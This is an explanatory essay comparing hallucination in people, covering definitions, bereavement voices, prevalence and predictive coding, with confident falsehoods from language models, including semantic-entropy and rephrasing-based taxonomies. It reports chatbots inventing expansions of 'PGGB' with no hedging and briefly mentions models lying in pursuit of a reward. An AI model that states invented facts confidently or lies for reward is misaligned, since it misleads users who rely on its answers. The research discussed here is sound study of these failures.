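# Hallucination in people and in large language models: how far the comparison holds

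## How brains perceive and how language models write

In medicine and psychology, hallucination means perceiving something that isn't there, such as a voice when no one is speaking. Since chatbots came into wide use, engineers and users have also applied the word to falsehoods that a language model produces fluently and with no sign of doubt. A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers disagree about how much the two kinds of hallucination have in common.

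Hallucinations in people are often undramatic. Kamp, Steffen and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory and Quasi-Sensory Experiences of the Deceased in Bereavement*, quote a bereaved person who heard a dead grandmother say "it's at the back", looked towards the back, and saw something there that needed turning. In one study they review, researchers interviewed 293 widows and widowers, about 13% of whom had heard their dead husband or wife. Hallucinations also occur without a bereavement. When Linszen, de Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrence and phenomenology of hallucinations in the general population*, surveyed 10,448 people online, 29.5% reported that in the past month they had heard something with no source, typically for an instant or a few seconds. Earlier surveys put hallucinations of any kind at 6–15%. Linszen and colleagues attribute their higher figure partly to their broad definition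 and to how easy it was to report an experience online.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of machine hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't spell PGGB, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three searched the web, said "I don't know" or asked for more context. All three were wrong. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024, *Building pangenome graphs*) developed to represent the variation among many genomes in a single graph.

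The voice and the invented names were both specific, and nothing outside the person or the chatbots had supplied them. The grandmother was not speaking, and nothing in the question pointed to a stock exchange. Both results also looked like ordinary successes. A grandmother might well say "it's at the back", and "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" could pass for a term from statistics. But the bereaved person heard the voice unprompted, while the chatbots produced text in reply to a question. How much the resemblance matters depends on how each result came about, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how perception and text generation work when nothing goes wrong.

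### Perception as inference

The senses do not receive enough information to determine what is in the world. *Perceptual distortions and deceptions* (Nour and Nour, 2017) describes this problem for vision, an idea that goes back to the philosopher George Berkeley. The image on the retina is flat, and an infinite number of three-dimensional scenes could have produced it. The image also combines the effects of lighting and surface color, so a dim patch may come from dark paper in the sun or white paper in the shade. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire-frame box, demonstrates the ambiguity because its front and back faces seem to swap places while the lines on the page stay the same.

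The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the classic answer, though Ibn al-Haytham had a version of it some 800 years earlier. In *The Facts of Perception*, an 1878 address, Helmholtz described sensations as "signs, not images" of their causes. A blow to the eyeball produces a sensation much like that of light, because the optic nerve yields only sensations of light, whatever excites it. People therefore have to learn what the signs stand for, much as a child learns the words of a language, and they then apply what they learned without noticing. Helmholtz called this unconscious inference, though he later dropped the phrase because Schopenhauer's followers were using it for something else. The inference has the form of a syllogism, in which past experience supplies a general rule, though not one in words, and the new sensation supplies the case to which the rule applies.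 *Predictions not commands*, a paper on the brain's control of movement, quotes Helmholtz's summary of the conclusion, which is that people see the objects that would have to be present to produce the same images on the retina.

Later researchers put the idea into the language of probability. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, gives the rule, which comes from Thomas Bayes, in the form that suits perception:

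$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H) \times P(H)$$

Here H is a hypothesis about the world and D is the sensory input. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before the input arrives. The sensory evidence, P(D | H), is how probable the input would be if H were true. Multiplying the two for each rival hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives the probability of each hypothesis after the input arrives.

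Suppose someone reading upstairs in the early evening hears the staircase creak. Either their partner is coming up or the wood is cooling. In this invented example, the partner is as likely as not to be on the stairs at this hour (a prior of 0.5), and a creak like this one has a probability of 0.6 if the partner is there and 0.1 if not. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.86 that it is the partner. If the partner is travelling and the prior is only 0.05, the same creak gives 0.24. If a tap is running in the next room, footsteps and cooling wood are harder to tell apart, and the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 might become 0.3 and 0.2. With the even prior, the creak then raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.6, because a less reliable signal changes the estimate less and leaves it closer to the prior expectation.

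People do get this particular judgement wrong. According to *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief*, many people in the first months after a death take sights and sounds to come from the person who has died, with footsteps on the stairs as a stock example, and generally realise at once that this cannot be so. (The explanation there is heightened attention to any cue of the missing person, which is not quite the same thing as a prior, though the two can work together.)

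That quick correction fits a more specific proposal about how brains carry out the inference, which neuroscientists call predictive coding. As Nour and Nour describe it, the brain keeps a running representation of the state of the world and compares incoming signals with it. A good match reinforces the representation. A mismatch produces a prediction error, which changes the representation, and the comparison starts again. Predictions travel from higher areas of the cortex down towards the sensory areas, and errors travel back up. In the simplest version the update is:

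new estimate = old estimate + weight × prediction error

The weight lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the signal is more reliable relative to the prediction. If the reader expects a footstep on the first stair and the sound seems to come from the fifth, the error is four stairs. A weight of 0.75 moves the estimate three stairs, to the fourth. If a running tap makes the sound less reliable and the weight drops to 0.25, the estimate moves one stair, to the second. One prominent theory of hallucination, the strong-prior account, concerns what happens when the weighting favours the prediction too much.

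*The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant* traces today's predictive theories of the brain to early work on machine perception, including a system named the Helmholtz machine, whose inventors described human perception as a "statistical inference engine". So theorists who now compare brains with predictive programs are using a theory of the brain that came partly from computer science.

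*The anticipating brain is not a scientist* disputes this picture from an ecological and enactive standpoint. It describes perception in terms of how an organism couples with its surroundings, and treats the mathematics behind many predictive theories as independent of Helmholtz's hypothesis-testing. Of the two equations above, Bayes' rule specifies what a good estimate would be given the prior and the evidence, while predictive coding is a claim about what neurons do. That claim could be false even if people's perceptual judgements followed Bayes' rule closely.

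### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A second program picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions, each conditional on everything before it:

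$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

A model's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the preceding text it can use. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "She lost it and was completely out of". The next word should be "her", or "his" if the sentence starts with "He". The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so they could use only "out of". Given equal numbers of the two sentences, such a model must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models use a design called the transformer, in which a step called attention lets the prediction at each position draw on any earlier part of the text. They still make mistakes in counting letters, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the model processing each token as a single unit rather than a string of letters.

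Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. Once the model has written "PGGB stands for Polynomial", it is continuing a text that already contains those words, so a technical word beginning with G becomes likely to follow. Barros points out that early mistakes can compound in this way. They don't always compound, because later text can correct them, and many current models write pages of intermediate working, also token by token, before the final answer.

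A language model usually chooses tokens partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 changes them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Low temperatures therefore keep to the most likely tokens, while high temperatures make the text more varied and, as de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, increase the risk of error. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always chooses the most likely token. This makes the output more repeatable but doesn't make it true, because the probabilities are about which token comes next in a text, and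 the most likely continuation can easily be a false sentence.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters and the prompt. The parameters are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever the model retains from its training text is spread across these numbers, not stored in a table with one entry per fact. Kalai and colleagues remark that a network is less reliable than a database of publication titles built from the same data. The prompt is all the text supplied on a particular occasion, including the question, earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's instructions and any attached documents. Some products also store notes about a user from one conversation to the next. De Boer and colleagues stress that this is explicit storage under the user's control, not a memory that the model continually updates. The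 question in the PGGB test was five words long, so nearly everything specific in the answers had to come from the parameters and from chance.

Training sets the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. Each prediction receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training makes small adjustments to the parameters to reduce the average penalty. The penalty does not measure truth as such, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it creates pressure towards false statements even when every sentence in the training text is correct. Post-training then reshapes the answers. In one common method, people compare alternative answers and training makes the preferred sort more probable.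 Another method rewards answers that a checker can confirm. Much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a usable assistant comes from post-training, including how readily the assistant abstains (declines to answer).

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents related to the question and adds passages from them to the prompt, and the model generates its answer from the longer text. A search for PGGB would quite likely have brought up the genomics software. The model still writes the answer by next-token prediction, so a good source in the prompt makes a correct answer much more probable but doesn't guarantee one.

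### Four levels of comparison

Published comparisons of human and machine hallucination can sound flatly opposed. Barros holds that both arise from prediction on incomplete information and may be inherent in any advanced intelligence. De Boer and colleagues place the likeness mainly in observable behaviour, and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. Yet they too describe brains and models as inference systems working under uncertainty. Some of the apparent conflict comes from the word "alike", which can refer to what a system puts out, to the problem it solves, to how it solves it, or to what being that system is like. A bird and an aeroplane both fly, and the two come out differently on each count:

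| Level | Question | Bird and aeroplane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | What comes out? | Both stay up and travel through the air. |
| Computation | What problem does the system solve? | Both need enough lift to carry their weight and enough thrust to overcome drag. |
| Mechanism | How does it solve the problem? | A bird flaps its wings with muscle. An airliner has fixed wings and gets its thrust from engines. |
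| Experience | What is it like, if anything? | Flying may well feel like something to a bird. Hardly anyone supposes that it does to an aeroplane. |

The word "computation" is a slight stretch for flying, but it fits perception and text generation well. Perception involves estimating the causes of a sensation, and text generation involves predicting the next token. It is debatable whether these are fundamentally the same problem, and outward behaviour alone can't settle it.

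A match within one row can also be partial. Flapping and jet propulsion are different mechanisms, but birds' wings and jets' wings both provide lift by pushing air downwards. Comparing only the airflow therefore reveals more in common than comparing the joints and fuel lines. Claims that brains and models share a mechanism should likewise be clear about the level of detail being compared.

What we can learn about one thing from another also depends on the level at which they are alike. An aeroplane stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and the smooth flow over the top breaks up. A biologist who knew this could expect birds to stall too, because the same kind of airflow holds both up. But the biologist would learn nothing about an injured flight muscle from a blocked fuel line, even though either can bring a flier down.

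## What counts as a hallucination in a person

Comparing hallucination in people and in language models requires a definition of hallucination in people, and psychiatrists have never fully agreed on one. The French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol brought the word into psychiatry in the early nineteenth century because "vision" covered only one sense. He defined a hallucination as a "thorough conviction of the perception of a sensation" when no outside object has acted on the senses. On this definition, hallucination is a kind of belief, because people who hallucinate only believe that they are perceiving. Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015), in *Hallucinations and related concepts*, note that later writers wrongly credited Esquirol with the phrase "perception without an object".

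Most current definitions describe an experience instead. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires an experience that resembles perception, has "the clarity and impact of a true perception" and occurs without outside stimulation of the sense organ (quoted in Foffani, 2023, *To be or not to be hallucinating*). In 1988, the psychologists Peter Slade and Richard Bentall had also required that the person be unable to direct or control the experience at will. Together, these definitions give four conditions: the experience is sensory, it has no matching stimulus, it seems real, and it is involuntary. The bereaved person who heard a grandmother's voice meets all four, but each condition has hard cases.

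### The four conditions

**Sensory quality.** Some people hear voices that have no sound. In *Experiences of hearing voices*, Woods, Jones and colleagues (2015) collected written accounts from 153 voice-hearers recruited through clinical networks, support groups and online forums. Fewer than half described voices they could not tell from ordinary sounds. Another 37% described a mixture of sound and thought, or something in between, and 9% had only thought-like voices. One participant wrote of "a silent scream". Most people with soundless or mixed experiences still called them voices.

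A strictly sensory definition excludes soundless voices, which many specialists would prefer to include. *Towards the DSM-6* (Moritz, Borgmann and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 136 experts on schizophrenia. Of those who answered the question, 76% agreed that a voice unlike a perception is still a hallucination if the person is convinced that it is real and external. The researchers had already published an article in favour of a broader definition and promoted it while recruiting, so the sample may be biased towards their view. A drawback of the broader definition is that soundless voices are hard to distinguish from thought insertion, the belief that someone else is putting thoughts into one's mind, which psychiatrists usually class as a delusion. *Thinking about hallucinations* describes a proposal to place the two on one spectrum of "audible thoughts".

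Read literally, the DSM-5 wording is too strict, because people can hallucinate while the relevant sense organ is being stimulated. In *The Philosophy and Psychology of Hallucination*, the philosopher Fiona Macpherson gives the example of a woman who sees her room accurately except that she hallucinates a cat on the carpet. Light is stimulating her eyes the whole time. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, avoids this problem by referring to the absence of the "appropriate" stimulus, which here would be a cat, in the text that CISMeF's *Hallucinations* reproduces.

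But an appropriate object can be present during a hallucination. Macpherson imagines someone who keeps hallucinating the same dagger and has described it in detail to a friend. The friend buys one just like it and, during the next hallucination, puts it exactly where the person seems to see it. The experience is now accurate, but the real dagger isn't causing it. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination. The case is very unlikely, but it shows that an experience counts as a hallucination because of how it is caused, not because it is false. A perceptual hallucination is therefore an experience of perceiving something when no matching external stimulus is producing it. Usually no such stimulus is present, so the simpler wording is adequate in most cases.

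An experience can feel like perception without the person believing it. In 1799 the Berlin publisher Friedrich Nicolai described seeing figures that he knew were unreal. Many people with Charles Bonnet syndrome (visual hallucinations after loss of sight) also know that what they see is unreal. Nicolai was not hallucinating by Esquirol's definition, because he lacked the conviction that the figures were real. Nineteenth-century French psychiatrists argued over such cases, and one of them, Brierre de Boismont, created a category of hallucinations "compatible with reason". Nicolai's experience counts as a hallucination under ICD-11, which allows that the person "may or may not have insight" into the unreality of the perception.

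Foffani explains how an experience can feel real to someone who knows it isn't. Reality monitoring, or judging whether an experience came from the world or from one's own mind, has a sensory level and a cognitive level. The sensory level makes something feel real, and the cognitive level lets the person know where it came from. Nicolai's figures felt real to him, but he knew they weren't. The feeling of reality also varies in strength. About 80% of the experts who answered Moritz and colleagues' survey agreed that hallucinations may lack the full force of normal perceptions.

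Swyer and Powers write in *Voluntary control of auditory hallucinations* (2020) that lack of control became part of the definition of hallucination only in the late twentieth century, reflecting the view that hallucinations differ from deliberate imagery. Researchers have since met people who hear vivid, real-seeming voices that start or stop at their request. One spiritualist medium described making an appointment with the spirit for "Thursday at 7:30". In a survey by Woods and colleagues, 45% of voice-hearers could influence their voices by engaging with them or exploring their meaning, while 22% said they had no influence. Asking a voice to leave is still different from choosing to imagine one, so it seems best to treat lack of control as typical of hallucinations but not required.

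### Illusions, dreams and other near neighbours

| Phenomenon | Example | What sets it apart from hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion | Hearing voices in the sound of running water | A real stimulus is producing the experience, and the person misperceives it. |
| Mental imagery | Picturing one's kitchen in order to count the cupboards | The person calls it up deliberately. |
| Dream | Walking through one's old school while asleep | The person is not awake. |
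| Pseudohallucination | A voice in one's thoughts that doesn't come through the ears | It seems to be inside the mind. |
| Delusion | Being sure that the neighbours are plotting, with no strange sights or sounds | It is a belief and needs no perception-like experience. |
| False memory | Remembering a dreamt conversation as one that took place | It concerns the past, and nothing need seem present now. |

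The running water example comes from the ICD-11 entry in CISMeF's *Illusions*. Illusions often persist even when the person knows they are wrong. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Other cases are hard to classify. In the Hermann grid, a lattice of black squares on white, grey patches seem to flicker where the white lines cross. Macpherson finds it difficult to decide whether the viewer sees the white crossings wrongly (an illusion) or hallucinates grey patches.

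Pseudohallucination is the least settled term in the table. The table's example comes from Hopkins Guides' *Hallucinations* and follows the German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, for whom a pseudohallucination lacks sensory solidity and seems to be inside the mind. For his Swiss contemporary Eugen Bleuler, it had full sensory clarity and seemed to be out in the world, but the person recognised it as false. Nicolai's figures would fit Bleuler's description better. Location is also a poor criterion in practice, because on its own it would exclude people who hear voices only internally. *How anxiety induces verbal hallucinations* cites one group in which 38% of voice-hearers heard them only that way and another in which 71% did. The DSM-5 no longer contains the term "pseudohallucination".

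The line between hallucination and delusion is also less sharp than the table suggests. Esquirol's view has had modern supporters, including the French psychiatrist Henri Ey, who held that hallucinations are secondary to false beliefs.

With dreams, the difficulty is in knowing which side of the line one is on. The DSM-5 definition does not ordinarily cover experiences while falling asleep or waking up, although clinicians routinely speak of "hypnagogic hallucinations", meaning those at sleep onset. In sleep paralysis, people feel awake and unable to move, and may sense an intruder in the room, but recent sleep recordings suggest that the brain is in a dreaming state. Foffani adds that people can later remember events from a realistic dream as if they had happened. (Confabulation, in which a person produces a false memory or account with no intent to deceive, is a separate clinical problem.)

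### A tone that nobody played

Psychologists often study hallucination with a detection task. A listener hears noise, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and says whether the tone was there. Answering "yes" to noise alone is a false alarm. It looks like a small hallucination produced by the experiment, since the listener reports a tone that was absent.

Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, warn that a false alarm may have nothing to do with what the listener heard, because people also lean towards answers that they expect to pay off. In their model, the listener says "yes" when

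$$\text{logit}(r) + \text{logit}(p) \ge 0$$

Here p is the listener's perceived probability that there was a tone, and r is the expected probability that saying "yes" will bring a reward. The logit of x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), which is negative when x is below 0.5 and positive when x is above it. Suppose p is 0.3, so the listener thinks there was probably no tone, but r is 0.8. The logits are about −0.85 and 1.39, which add up to 0.54, so the listener still says "yes".

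For this reason Buck and colleagues concentrate on false alarms that listeners make with high confidence. Among both patients and the general population, people more prone to hallucinations make more false alarms and are surer of them. This is good evidence that confident false alarms are related to hallucination, but it doesn't show that each one is a hallucination. The wording of the confidence question also matters. In the example, the model's confidence that there was a tone is 0.3, but its confidence in "yes" as the answer to give is about 0.63.

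### How common hallucinations are

Estimates of how common hallucinations are in the general population depend heavily on the question asked. The figure of nearly 30% from Linszen and colleagues' online survey covers brief sounds of any kind. For voices alone, Swyer and Powers give a range of 7–15%. Experiences at the edge of sleep may inflate some figures. Foffani lists ten widely used clinical scales for hallucinations and finds that none has a separate item for these experiences, so respondents may count them as hallucinations.

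Toh, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing voices and other altered perceptual experiences*, bring together estimates for psychiatric conditions:

| Condition | Hearing | Seeing | Touch or bodily sensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schizophrenia spectrum disorders | 64–80% | 23–31% | 9–19% |
| Bipolar disorder | 11–63% | 26% | 29% |
| Major depression | 5–40% | 23% | 39% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 9% | 5% | 3% |
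| Borderline personality disorder | 22–50% | 11–50% | 15–47% |
| Dissociative identity disorder | 55–83% | 83% | 90% |

The ranges are wide partly because studies use different definitions and questionnaires, and Toh and colleagues caution that consistent patterns are hard to identify. A single percentage in the table is one study's estimate, so it is no more certain than a range. Even so, hearing voices is clearly not specific to schizophrenia. Visual hallucinations are also well known in eye disease, Parkinson's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies.

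Many researchers infer that hallucinations lie on a continuum from healthy to clinical experience. The best evidence comes from people who hear voices regularly and have never sought treatment. Swyer and Powers report that these people's voices resemble patients' voices in loudness, location and duration. The two groups differ in how they interpret the voices, how hostile the voices seem and how much control they have over them. Of 12 studies that compared control, 10 found that people not seeking treatment had more, and 2 found no difference. Woods and colleagues found that participants without a diagnosis were less likely to associate their voices with fear or depression. They found no other differences, but only 26 participants said they had never received a diagnosis, so the study could easily have missed some differences.

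These findings fit one of several models that researchers have proposed, in which voice-hearing lies on a continuum and distress is partly separate from it. They don't show that all voices have the same cause, because similar experiences can arise in different ways. They also provide little evidence about the momentary sounds that account for many of the experiences counted in population surveys. The clinical implication is less contentious. In *Auditory hallucinations, not necessarily a hallmark of psychotic disorder*, Waters, Blom and colleagues object to a DSM-5 category that allows a diagnosis based on persistent voices alone.

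### Which conditions require an experience

To count as a hallucination, an experience must have a sensory quality and feel real. *Studying Hallucinations Within the NIMH RDoC Framework* quotes a definition by the psychologists André Aleman and Frank Larøi that begins with "a conscious sensory experience". Philosophers disagree about whether anything without experience could hallucinate.

The stimulus condition, that nothing in the input accounts for the report, can apply to any system that takes input and gives reports. Conviction partly carries over, because a system can attach a high probability to its report or act on it without checking. Lack of control is harder to apply. A system may give a report that no one asked for and keep giving it after being told to stop, but calling the report involuntary suggests that the system has a will.

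The psychiatrist and historian Germán Berrios defined hallucinations as "verbal reports of sensory experiences", with or without insight, that no relevant stimulus supports. A machine can produce the verbal report. In the tone experiment, the researcher records what the loudspeaker played, what the listener answered and how sure the listener was, and could record the same three things for a program connected to a microphone. With a human listener, the researcher also knows what hearing a tone is like, which is a further reason to think that a confident "yes" describes something heard.

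## What counts as a hallucination in a language model

The computer scientists who first borrowed the word "hallucination" worked on computer vision, where one problem was turning a small, blurred picture into a sharp one. A blurred face doesn't contain enough information to show the exact shape of an eyebrow, so a program has to fill in plausible detail. Eric Mjolsness used the word in a doctoral thesis in 1986, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a method of "face hallucination". The word didn't imply an experience, or even a fault. Users of the program wanted the added detail, though it might not match the real person.

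"Hallucination" became a criticism when people began applying it to text. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote that a small language model had hallucinated a link in a citation, and in 2017 Google researchers used the word for machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. In 2021 Meta warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true". The uses in vision and translation keep one condition of the clinical term, because the output contains something specific that the input doesn't account for. Meta's definition drops that condition and requires only that a statement be false and confidently made.

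### Unfaithful, false or arbitrary

Translation and summarising start from a source text, so researchers on these tasks called an output a hallucination when it was unfaithful to the source. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe the standard division of such errors. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source can't confirm. Suppose a news report reads "The museum reopened on Tuesday after two years of repairs." A summary with "Wednesday" in it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that the museum dates from 1912 contains an extrinsic one, even if 1912 is the right year. One of the papers that Kim and colleagues examined has the title *Hallucinated but Factual!*

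A chatbot that answers a question from its parameters alone has no source to be unfaithful to. Researchers therefore began to compare its statements with facts about the world, and some surveys now separate faithfulness hallucinations from factuality hallucinations. The summary containing 1912 may be true even though it is unfaithful, while a summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the news report is faithful but false. It seems best to use "model hallucination" for both problems, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true without signalling doubt.

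Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that, in their view, the broad category covers too many mechanisms. They use "confabulation", in a narrower and more technical sense than the clinical one, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance choices of tokens). For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly answers G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS, and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Their definition excludes falsehoods learned from training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

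To find arbitrary answers, they put the same question to a model ten times and measure how much the meaning varies. A language model judges whether each answer logically implies another, given the question. If the implication runs both ways, the two answers go into the same group. The semantic entropy is then

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. The simplest estimate of that probability is the share of the ten answers in the group. If six answers name G12C and four name G12D, the semantic entropy is about 0.67. If all ten mean the same thing it is 0, and if all ten differ it is about 2.30. The grouping matters because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings. Ten answers divided 4, 3 and 3 among those wordings have an entropy of about 1.09 if one counts strings,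 but a semantic entropy of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. For a right and a wrong answer chosen at random, semantic entropy was lower for the right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 69% for entropy over wordings and 70% for a method that has the model judge whether its own answer is true. These figures count every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect, so 79% probably understates how well it detects arbitrary ones.

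Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary answers are a main category of error. That may have been true of the models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, but the proportion of arbitrary errors could easily differ in current models. The method can also group answers incorrectly. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1 October 1998" on some runs and "1998" on others, and the method treated these as different meanings. More importantly, low semantic entropy doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because a model that wrongly answers G12D every time has a semantic entropy of 0.

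### Confident errors and the rephrasing test

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues defined hallucination as confident incorrectness. By "confident" they mean only that the response doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. A model may assign an answer a probability of 30% and still be confident in this sense. Kim and colleagues argue that the older criterion of plausibility no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other output, because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. A falsehood stated without hedging is also more dangerous than a hedged one, since the reader has no cue to check it.

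Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by whether the model can answer the same question correctly when it is worded differently. The idea comes from a well-known psychology experiment in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They readily answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues use the term for a wrong answer from a model that can answer an equivalent question correctly. The parallel is a little loose, because the Moses question contains a false name that people fail to notice, whereas the questions in Kim and colleagues' test are sound. In both cases, though, the person or model gives a wrong answer despite having the relevant information.

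For each question Q, the test uses the original prompt, c₀, and a set of variants, V(Q). The variants combine up to 30 paraphrases with different instructions and different settings for choosing tokens, and none of them adds a hint. Write r(c) for the response under condition c. If r(c₀) is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \mathrm{correct}(r(c)) = 1\\
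\text{Expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \mathrm{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \mathrm{unc}(r(c)) = 1\\
\text{Confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \mathrm{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{unc}(r(c)) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Here c ranges over the original prompt and all the variants, and unc(r(c)) = 1 means the response expresses uncertainty. If any response is right, the error is a semantic illusion. If none is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. If every response is false and none expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. Adding variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper bound on how often the knowledge is inaccessible. In practice the labels mostly stop changing after about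 ten paraphrases.

The two papers use "confabulation" in conflicting ways, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both. If a model asked for sotorasib's target answers correctly (G12C) on some runs and wrongly (G12D) on others, Farquhar and colleagues call this confabulation. Kim and colleagues call it a semantic illusion if the model answered the original prompt with G12D, and don't count it as a hallucination if it answered with G12C.

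| Answers to the same question, starting with a wrong one | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sometimes G12D, sometimes G12C | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong target each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always G12D | Outside their category | Confabulation |

Answers of the kind in the middle row do occur. Farquhar and colleagues asked a LLaMA 2 model about STARD10, a protein that transports lipids, and its answers variously described the protein as a regulator of cell growth signals, of the cell's skeleton and of genetic recombination. Both schemes need repeated answers to the same question, so neither can classify the one answer each of the three chatbots gave about PGGB.

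The definitions have an awkward consequence because they label questions, not individual responses. If a model answers the original prompt with a falsehood but says "I don't know" to one of the variants, the question is labelled expressed uncertainty and the falsehood no longer counts as a hallucination. This makes a large difference to the results. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the figures became 4% and 32%, though someone who used the original wording might have received the same falsehood either way.

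Few researchers use a definition as strict as this one. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted unfaithful output, and 4% counted inconsistency within a response. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

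Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using trivia and other factual questions and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Semantic illusions were much easier to correct than confabulations. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. One objection is that this comparison is circular, since a confabulation is by definition an error that survives rephrasing. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrases. This reply is only partly convincing, because a question that a model gets wrong under every variant is probably harder, and most methods would do worse on harder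 questions.

Seven of the detection methods use uncertainty to score how likely a response is to be a hallucination. Surprisingly, their average score was highest for expressed uncertainty, at 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure, because expressed uncertainty isn't a hallucination. But a question can be labelled as expressed uncertainty because of a response to a variant that wasn't part of the methods' input. If the answer to the original question was flatly false, a high score was correct.

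The results for confabulations are easier to interpret. Once the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the same seven methods missed half of the confabulations that remained, though some did far better than others. Among the uncertainty methods, those that read the network's internal activity detected confabulations best. This makes sense, because a falsehood stated flatly contains no verbal sign of doubt.

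### Five borderline cases

The definitions disagree most about statements that are true by accident, or false for reasons unlike those behind an invented name.

| Case | False about the world? | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Label from Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucky guess | No | No | No hallucination |
| Requested fiction | Yes, if taken literally | No, since it makes no claim | None, since there is no right answer |
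| Outdated fact | Yes | No, if the answer is stable | Confabulation, if no variant gives the current fact |
| Myth learned from training data | Yes | No | Confabulation, or semantic illusion if some variant gives the truth |
| Deliberate lie | Yes | No | Any of the three, depending on the variants |

Lucky guesses show how far these definitions are from the human one, under which a hallucinated dagger is still a hallucination even if a real dagger is in the same place. A model that invents a museum's founding year and happens to be right has produced the year the same way it would have produced a wrong one. Only a definition that includes unsupported statements, like the one used in the older work on summaries, counts the correct year as a hallucination.

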